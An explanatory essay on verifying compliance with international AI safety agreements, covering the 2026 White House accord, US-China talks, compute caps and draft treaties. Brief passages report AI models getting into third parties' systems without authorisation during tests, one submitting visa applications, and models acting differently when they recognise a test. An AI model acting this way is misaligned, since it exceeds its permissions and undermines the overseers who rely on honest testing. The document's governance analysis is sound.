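# Verification and Common Knowledge of Compliance in International AI Safety Agreements

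## What has been promised, and what it means to know that others comply

In international AI safety agreements, states or AI companies promise one another to show restraint or take certain precautions when building the most capable AI systems. Verification means finding out whether the others keep such promises. Arms controllers have worked on it since the Cold War, but it is new in AI. Existing AI promises are voluntary and mostly give one side no means of checking another.

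Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop, for two years, all training of AI systems above a certain size. (During training, a model learns from data, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.) A year later, officials in Washington have satellite pictures of a large new data centre in northern China. They can estimate how much electricity it uses, but they cannot tell from the pictures whether its chips are training a forbidden system or answering ordinary users' questions. Officials in Beijing have the same problem with a data centre in Texas. Both governments may want the pause to last, and both may be keeping to it. But each stands to lose a lot if it alone holds back, so each must keep deciding whether what it knows about the other is good enough to justify continuing. How good does that knowledge have to be, and does each government need to know that the other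 has it?

No government had signed an agreement of that kind by early December 2026. What exists is weaker.

### The promises so far

In May 2024, a group of AI companies adopted voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to consider, again "as appropriate", findings from independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments choose. In practice, each company decides what is appropriate and answers mostly to itself for keeping its public promises.

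The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more specific. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the government's later announcement lists as SpaceX. The name is slightly misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Under the two-page text, as described by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should run controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive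 all the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that came out of a meeting between the companies and Trump's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

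All of this remains voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. That seems right at least for reporting, since the auditor's findings go to the board of the company that hired the auditor, and the terms as Mascellino describes them give the other five signatories no right to see them. The accord is also domestic. It bears on international agreements mainly because any treaty between the United States and China would have to cover these same companies, and the checks they accept now are a likely starting point.

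Alongside the accord, the US government has begun to demand that companies report accidents. In October the task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force and is chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". An incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications prompted the warning, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that a defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so for now the demand depends on whatever other leverage the government has.

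The United States and China have promised each other even less. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of their September 2026 summit in Washington. The American account records a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents. In the Chinese account, the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", and AI must stay under human control. Because neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with verification or enforcement, Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, and not as arms control.

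The United States and China held a first round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the September summit, described that as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the meeting, but Washington issued no matching statement for some time.

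According to China's account of the September summit, AI must stay under human control. Two governments could both accept this but understand the promise differently, and satellites could not resolve the difference. One might think a person must approve each important thing a system does, and the other that somebody only has to be able to switch it off.

### What an outsider could see

A party, meaning a state or company that has made a commitment to others, can promise to limit training or chips, follow a safety practice, or inform others. These promises differ greatly in how visible compliance is to outsiders.

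None of the commitments above caps the size of training runs or the number of chips. So far, such caps appear only in proposals. One proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses a model treaty against building superintelligence. MIRI's governance team published the full text, which is more than fifty pages long, in November 2025.

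Limits on large-scale training appeal to treaty designers because such training needs a lot of physical hardware. Compute means the chips and processing used to train and run models. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, makes the case for checking compute. Frontier training cannot be done without it, and the amount needed has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips sit in big clusters that an outsider can find, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone can copy them.

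Engineers count the compute of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) that learns from 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

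Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. Twenty thousand chips half as fast as an H100 count as 10,000. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that, so 10,000 of them would train the example model in about 17 days. A thousand would need nearly six months. A treaty could cap FLOP, which would limit how large a training run anyone may carry out, or H100-equivalents, which would limit how fast a party could carry one out.

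Safety practices leave much less evidence behind. A company tests a model for dangerous abilities, or monitors how it behaves inside the company, on its own machines, and it keeps the records. An auditor with access could confirm that the tests took place, but not that the model is safe, because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, current methods for understanding the inner workings of frontier models are not reliable enough to prove anything about them to another party. The Seoul commitments and most of the White House accord are promises about such practices, and some companies have since tied their own safety policies to what their rivals do.

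If a company has a duty to inform a government of incidents, a report shows the government that the company is complying, but when no report arrives, the government can't tell whether the company withheld one or had no incident to report. Sometimes the facts come out another way. For example, visa applications go to a government department, which might notice something strange about them. But if a model misbehaved entirely inside its developer's network, outsiders would have no such chance to notice.

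### Complying, trying and checking

Compliance is doing what the commitment says. Good-faith effort is a sincere attempt to comply, which may fall short and which others may be unable to check. Either can occur without the other. Under the White House accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third parties' systems without authorisation during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. If that happened again next spring at a company that had done everything it could think of to prevent it, the company would have made a good-faith effort but would not have complied. Another company might meet the deadline without acting in good faith by hiring, on 30 December, the auditor it thought least likely to look closely.

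Monitoring is gathering information about what a party does, from satellite pictures, chip sales, inspectors' visits or employees who talk. Verification is using that information to judge, to a stated degree of confidence, whether the party complies. An analyst who reports heavy power use at a data centre is monitoring, and moves on to verifying when she uses such evidence to conclude that there is a nine in ten chance that no run there exceeded the cap last year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification more loosely, as the ability of one party "to attest to the actions of another party". The definition should include the degree of confidence because evidence about a rival is almost never complete, and a government deciding whether to keep holding back has to act on a probability.

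The Board also lists the purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting a compliant party show that it is complying. A method can serve one of these purposes well and another poorly. For example, surprise inspections of a few sites a year may miss most violations but still deter a cautious party from cheating. They do little to help a compliant party show its compliance if inspectors never visited its sites.

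### Who knows, and who knows that they know

Two neighbours agree not to water their lawns during a drought. Ann looks over the fence and sees that Ben's grass is brown. She now has private knowledge, because she knows that Ben is complying and he doesn't know that she knows. If Ben has also looked at Ann's grass, each knows that both lawns are dry, which is mutual knowledge. The agreement can still fail, because Ben, who never saw Ann looking, may think that she suspects him, expect her to give up and start watering, and water his own lawn first. If instead they talk at the fence with both brown lawns in plain view, each knows that both lawns are dry, each knows that the other knows this, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. This is common knowledge, for which logicians and economists have a formal theory.

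States can be in any of these positions. A spy's report gives one government private knowledge of what the other is doing. If both have good spies, they may have mutual knowledge, but neither may want to admit it, since doing so could expose the source. A joint inspection with a report that both governments sign comes close to producing the common knowledge that the neighbors get from the conversation at the fence.

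### Evidence for whom

The other parties to an agreement decide whether it lasts. They want detailed evidence of compliance, but they are also the people a party most wants to keep such details from, since even the location and size of a data centre can reveal information of military or commercial value.

Parties can avoid this problem by using an inspectorate that examines the evidence on everyone's behalf and shares its conclusions without revealing the secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one arrangement, in which a developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the owners of the chips would confirm the notice before letting the work start. Neither the United States nor China is well prepared to carry out the national part of this arrangement. In the United States, according to the Asia Society, most of the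 government's expertise in testing models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with companies through voluntary arrangements and has no authority over releases. China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

The remaining audience is the public, which includes researchers, smaller companies and every country outside the agreement. It learns little from current American practice. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to hand over their most capable models for a classified evaluation up to 30 days before release, and officials reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing its own test reports for the time being. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the voluntary framework that followed in August. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter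 re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The government may well learn a lot from these reviews, but rival companies and the Chinese government learn nothing from them.

Views differ on how much of this an agreement needs. One is that parties will hold back only if each can prove to all the others, with evidence they can check, that it is complying. Another is that a general expectation of good-faith effort is enough, even where nobody can confirm that effort. A third is that each state should rely on its own satellites and intercepts, which arms controllers call national technical means, and on the threat of a response if it catches another state cheating.

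## The case that restraint needs proof that others comply

The argument for demanding proof has four steps:

1. A party that holds back while its rival carries on pays a heavy price.
2. A party that secretly carries on while its rival holds back gains a great deal.
3. Promises and past conduct do not reveal whether a party is secretly carrying on.
4. So a prudent party will hold back only if it would notice a violation in time to respond.

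If this is right, the two-year pause imagined earlier could collapse even though neither government had cheated.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint makes sense for a government only if it is confident enough that its rival is restrained too. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who once chaired Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks governments can have this confidence without trusting each other or agreeing about privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. They would need to agree only on a few outcomes that neither wants, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves, and choose in advance some warning signs that these outcomes are getting close. When the signs appeared, both would slow or stop particular kinds of development. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible,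 so she asks for detection that is likely enough, and penalties that are severe enough, to make complying the better choice.

Some of Wagman's warning signs would be hard for a rival to see. A surge in chip use might show up in electricity consumption, but a rise in the share of research that AI does by itself happens inside a company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed stationing independent evaluators in companies. Wagman points out that this would help inside each company, but Washington still would not know whether Beijing is complying.

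### The price of holding back alone

When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as a new case of the old diplomatic problem of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word. Vance feared that if AI becomes as important to military and economic power as many people expect, a country that stopped for two years while its rival went on might never catch up.

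One objection is that the leading country has time to wait. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts American computing power at ten times China's, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. A few extra weeks of safety tests would use up very little of that. This is a good answer to the claim that every safety rule would make America lose the race, but a two-year pause would use up the whole lead. The lead may also be smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's model treaty, estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. The objection also doesn't apply to China, which is already behind.

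Scher and colleagues give a different reason for a country not to stop alone. They think superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it, so losing the race matters much less. But a country that stopped while others continued would give up the benefits of AI and still face the danger.

### What a hidden violation would gain

A government has more to gain from breaking a pause secretly than openly, because an open breach starts a race, while a secret one lets it advance as its rival keeps to the pause, at least until somebody notices.

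AI chips are valuable enough to support a large illegal trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. This is weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would cheat on a treaty, because the smugglers were breaking American law, not a promise made by Beijing.

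The main objection is that a government that understood the dangers would not want to cheat. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) points out that AI systems that went rogue or helped terrorists would cause turmoil whichever country had made them. The more seriously both governments take such risks, the less a secret project would tempt them, but they would have to take them very seriously. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a deal between the United States and China, considered a case in which each government could run superintelligent systems without the other finding out. The commenter thought both might refuse out of fear of the systems themselves, but only if they were much more convinced of the danger than they need to be to sign a deal.

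That seems right to me of smaller violations as well.

A government might accept that superintelligence is too dangerous to build and still think that one training run slightly above the cap would be safe enough and worth doing.

### Why promises do not settle it

A government that was cheating would make the same public statements as one that was complying. A long record of apparent compliance is evidence only if earlier violations would have become known.

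In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that a safety pledge without outside checks does little to reassure Washington, however sincere it may be. Beijing, meanwhile, cannot separate tests based on American companies' closed models from the interests of those companies. Dong thinks scientists from both countries should work on the checks now, while trust is scarce, rather than rebuild trust first, as people often propose. Third parties would repeat the tests of a model's most dangerous abilities before its release. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran and what it did, and cryptography could prove such facts to an outsider without revealing the model itself.

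Dong concedes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and concludes that verification has to be continuous. These checks also cover only the models that a party presents for testing, so a party that wanted to cheat could train another model elsewhere and never present it.

Formal proof of compliance may matter less if secrets come out anyway. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies leak constantly, because employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards, and because foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into the networks. The article uses this to play down the harm of letting inspectors in, but if it is true, a hidden project would also have trouble staying hidden. Still, leaks may not expose everything. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled chips, less than half of Epoch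 AI's middle estimate. A secret state project would presumably also guard its work better than a company does, and a leak after two years might come too late.

### Noticing in time

How soon inspectors must detect a violation depends partly on how fast a cheater could work. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in their draft, assuming low-precision arithmetic that roughly doubles the chips' speed. On the same assumptions, a thousand H100s would take 12 days. Inspectors who visited once a year could arrive eleven months after the run had ended.

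*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats proof of compliance as a political matter as much as a technical one, because whether states can reach an agreement at all may depend on how well each could tell that the others were complying. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that advocates expect too much of verification. Monitoring can help establish that a state has broken a rule, but it gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule when its leaders or its relative power change. Even with monitoring, the parties still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

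The first part of this does not refute the argument, because in step four proof is necessary but need not be sufficient. Two governments that could see everything might still quarrel. The second part is more damaging to the claim, common among supporters of *AI 2040*, that a deal could be "trustless". Verification can replace trust in a rival's word, but only with trust in people and devices that each side has had a chance to choose or examine.

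### A treaty for governments that expect cheating

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for two governments that assume the worst of each other. The United States and China would make up its executive council at first, and either could veto a decision. The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

| Compute used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
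| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be six times the limit. Several models that companies had already trained by 2025 would also exceed it, and the draft bans further training of those models above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

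Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site the government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips, gather them into declared sites and hand over a register of them, which they would then update every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until its destruction was certified.

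Scher and colleagues decided against relying on voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Under the draft, foreign inspectors would therefore watch each government collect its chips, while intelligence agencies looked for any it had missed. Verification would then continue at the declared sites for as long as the chips were there. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If doubt remained about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

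Counting chips would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. So the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. To verify the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

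Critics worry that these measures amount to a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that nobody would need to watch ordinary computers, because training one frontier model on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. That is reassuring about chips today, but less so if training keeps requiring less computing power, and it doesn't address the worry about interviewing scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers, but they think a race to superintelligence would give far more power to far fewer people.

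### Plan A

*AI 2040*, also called Plan A, proposes that AI development continue under joint control. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026, with Thomas Larsen as lead author. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government follows the group's recommendations and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

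*Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor speaking only for himself, explains the mechanics. The two governments first tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. Next, they look for existing chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and the governments can trace most of the remaining chips through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where each can inspect the other's and install monitoring equipment. The equipment does not exist yet but could be ready in one to two years.

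That leaves 1.5% of the chips. In the plan, the group assumes that China has hidden them all and is using them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. This estimate is rough, because the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects and the group remains substantially uncertain, according to *Additional research for Plan A*.

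Whether 98.5% is good enough depends on the agreement, because longer and stricter restraint leaves room for fewer hidden chips. If China has around two million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's figures imply, 1.5% is 30,000. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 30,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten hours, so a hidden stock that large would make their cap meaningless. Under Plan A, the inspected data centres keep developing better systems, and a hidden project with so few chips should fall further behind them. Under a halt that lasted for decades, the inspected data centres would not be advancing, so the hidden project would not fall further behind.

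Plan A also covers monitoring in much more detail than decision-making. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining at length how to make all computing visible to both governments but giving them no procedure for making decisions. Suppose inspectors report that a new model is more capable than anyone expected, and one government wants to stop while the other doesn't. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would settle some disputes of this kind by veto, in favour of whoever wanted to say no.

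### Must the proof come first?

In its strong form, the argument implies that there should be no agreement until reliable verification exists. AI Frontiers attributes this view to sceptics of a slowdown, including some groups that would like to see one. They argue that governments will not accept monitoring that exposes their secrets, and that monitoring that protects secrets cannot yet withstand a state that tampers with its own chips. A slowdown might therefore have to wait for years of research. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo attributed to China hawks the still stricter position that the United States should not even restrain its own companies until it is sure that China will do the same.

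The weak form, which AI Frontiers itself supports, is to start with what the parties can already check and build up from there. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, but the article argues that a slowdown could begin before those tools are ready and that better ones could come during it. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that inspectors could start checking the location of chips immediately if they had access to the data centres.

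Such access is a lot to ask, because a company would be showing a rival government nearly everything it knows. The article's main reply is that spies could steal most of it anyway, which is unlikely to reassure the company. But the strong form of the case also has a weakness, as the treaty's rule about switching chips off shows. Inspectors can tell that a chip has no power, even though they may not be able to tell what a running chip is doing. Two governments could therefore pause without any new technology if they wanted to badly enough to leave a great many expensive chips idle.

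Waiting may also make verification harder. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and secret state facilities to become more likely as governments realise what AI is worth. In late 2025 they thought secure monitoring built into chips was two to five years away, the same estimate others had made about a year earlier, and they knew of no significant progress in the meantime.

Most of the people discussed here hold some version of the weak form. Dong wants scientists to start work on verification mechanisms before political trust exists, and Wagman accepts imperfect detection. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he somewhat regretted a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China, because serious domestic rules would make a deal more likely. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, but Brookings' *How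 the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating that dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

Scher and colleagues combine the two forms. Their ban on large training runs would include inspections from the start, but it would be preceded by confidence-building and transparency measures that are much less demanding for either side. They also consider gathering chips in stages, starting with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, followed by those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

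## The case that widespread good-faith effort is enough

Published safety policies, incident reports and regular talks may be enough, and they are much easier to arrange than inspections. If nearly every party sincerely tries to keep its promises, most promises will hold, and the rest will mostly fail because the wording was unclear or the party lacked the means to comply. Clearer wording, technical help and patient discussion do more about such failures than inspectors and penalties, which do little.

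The best-known defence of this view is about treaties on arms, trade and the environment. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom break such treaties on purpose. Chayes and Chayes treat general compliance as a working assumption and give reasons for finding it plausible, because they doubt that anyone could prove it. People often repeated the legal scholar Louis Henkin's claim that almost all nations keep almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, but Chayes and Chayes knew of nobody who had supplied evidence. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score that. The rival claim, that governments keep promises only while it suits them, is just as hard to test.

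### Why a government might keep its word unwatched

Governments have too little time to reconsider every promise. Once a treaty takes effect, officials write it into their routines, and anyone who wants to break it must first persuade colleagues who are used to following it. Governments can also refuse to sign. They usually accept a text only after their own departments have bargained over it, often for years, so most of what they sign suits them fairly well.

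Breaking a promise also provokes a stronger reaction than doing the same thing without having promised. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union. Without the treaty, the United States would have answered a new Soviet missile defence with its own defence or another countermove. A Soviet defence built in breach of the treaty would have damaged relations in every field for a long time.

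All of this would help a two-year AI pause. A government that had told its companies to stop, and its officials to make sure they did, would have trouble reversing course in secret, because many people would have to go along with it. The argument is weaker for a small project inside an intelligence agency, where secrecy is routine and few colleagues would object.

Chayes and Chayes do not expect perfect compliance. Drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour above the speed limit, and the police mostly tolerate it. A treaty can likewise survive violations if they stay at a level the parties accept. That level is lower when national security is at stake, but it is not zero. The Soviet Union built an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The United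 States complained for years, the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. However, a radar of that size is hard to hide, while the other side might never detect a forbidden training run inside an ordinary data centre.

### Three ways to fall short without cheating

If governments rarely cheat on purpose, they must often fall short for other reasons. Chayes and Chayes blame vague wording, lack of capacity, and the time that large changes take. There are already examples of all three among AI companies.

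Vague wording lets a party judge its own conduct generously. In the 1980s, the Pentagon tested parts of a space-based missile defence that the ABM Treaty restricted. A special legal unit checked each test against detailed rules and found that the devices lacked the power or the design to count as forbidden components. But the rules were secret, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the features that mattered. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same argument from the Soviet Union.

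In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a similar dispute over OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy seemed to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

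The same dispute shows a lack of capacity, because OpenAI said it had no robust way to test whether a model could work by itself for that long. A company cannot reliably keep a promise that depends on a measurement it doesn't know how to make, and fining it would not fix that. Chayes and Chayes found the same problem in the Montreal Protocol. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. China has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks, so it could sincerely promise to test its models and run into similar trouble.

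Delay can also make a party look worse than it is. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version appeared in August, six months after the deadline. On a charitable reading, xAI was a young company that needed more time, but its conduct afterward is harder to excuse. In the new framework, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

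For cases like this, Chayes and Chayes recommend what they call jawboning. The other parties keep asking for an explanation, in public and in private, and respond to each reasonable excuse by clarifying a rule or offering help. A party acting in good faith will eventually comply, while one acting in bad faith runs out of excuses and must either comply or break the rule openly, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful state. This only works if others find out about the conduct, so Chayes and Chayes include transparency among their remedies. Even on their view, then, the parties need information about one another, though much less than proof.

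### Caution that does not depend on rivals

Parties to an AI agreement may have a motive that parties to a trade agreement lack. A company that thinks its next model might escape its control has a reason to test the model whatever its rivals do. Chayes and Chayes make the general point using the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a party that gains more from a shared benefit than it contributes will keep contributing even if others stop. They conclude that scholars have overestimated the free-rider problem, although they accept that an agreement might collapse if enough parties, or one very important party, defected.

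Precautions by some parties can also lower the danger for everyone, even if no one verifies them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is about 18%. If seven developers take precautions that cut their own chance to 0.5%, and the other three do nothing, the total falls to about 9%.

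This calculation assumes that all ten are equally dangerous and that the three careless ones do not speed up. If most of the danger comes from whoever has the most capable system, and precautions slow the seven down, one of the three may take the lead, which would remove much of the benefit. The argument therefore works well for precautions that cause little delay, such as protecting models from theft, but poorly for a pause.

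Supporters of relying on good-faith effort can reply that the alternative may be no agreement for years. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues report that no technology for verifying how others use AI chips is mature yet, and that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. They still want verification and public money to develop it, but they also list steps that need no new technology. For example, companies could publish how far AI has automated their research, and Congress could require them to report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give companies 72 hours to do so.

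### Starting with light reporting

Light duties could also grow into heavier ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a path for companies that train the largest models:

| What a company does at first | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Tells its government before a frontier training run | Submits a risk assessment and, in time, waits for approval |
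| Describes how it protects its models from theft | Meets stricter standards, with help from intelligence agencies |
| Reports large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs | Gives auditors anonymised records of chip use, then admits inspectors |
| Shares the results of its own safety tests | Lets independent testers examine the model before a regulator decides on its release |

An international agency would develop in the same gradual way. In Belfield's scheme, it begins with tests of frontier models and cooperation among national AI safety institutes. It then works out common safeguards, and only later monitors compliance and tries out inspections of data centres.

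The ozone agreements followed a similar course, which Chayes and Chayes offer as a model. In 1985 governments promised little more than to cooperate on research and exchange information, but that agreement led to stronger ones. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same year.

But Belfield doesn't think good faith is enough in the long run. His scheme ends with inspections, and he would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed outside it. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which is a problem if dangerous systems arrive sooner. Light duties can also be weakened over time. Belfield was building partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, four months after Belfield wrote.

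### Do parties comply only because they promised so little?

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agree that governments mostly keep their treaties and that punishment is rare. But they think the scholars they call the managerial school, including Chayes and Chayes, have drawn the wrong lesson from this.

They illustrate the mistake with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can likewise choose easier treaties.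 If they avoid treaties that they expect someone to break, a high rate of compliance is weak evidence of what would happen under a harder one.

What matters, according to Downs and colleagues, is the depth of an agreement: how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two countries that cut tariffs to show why depth calls for punishment. Each country gains if both cut, but gains even more if it alone cheats. When one cheats, the other stops cooperating for some number of periods, T. In simplified form, cheating does not pay as long as

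gain from cheating ≤ loss per period of punishment × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ᵀ).

The 0.95 means that countries value each period slightly less than the one before. With two periods of punishment, the sum in brackets is about 1.85, and with endless punishment it approaches 19. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In Downs and colleagues' example, tariffs start at 100%. Two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

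The historical evidence partly fits. The 1972 arms agreement between the superpowers froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was not building any. The 1979 SALT II agreement allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most CFC reductions came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which makes it a less impressive example than Chayes and Chayes suggest. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it easier to retaliate against violators. Downs and colleagues also describe plain cheating. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, which is hard to blame on vague wording.

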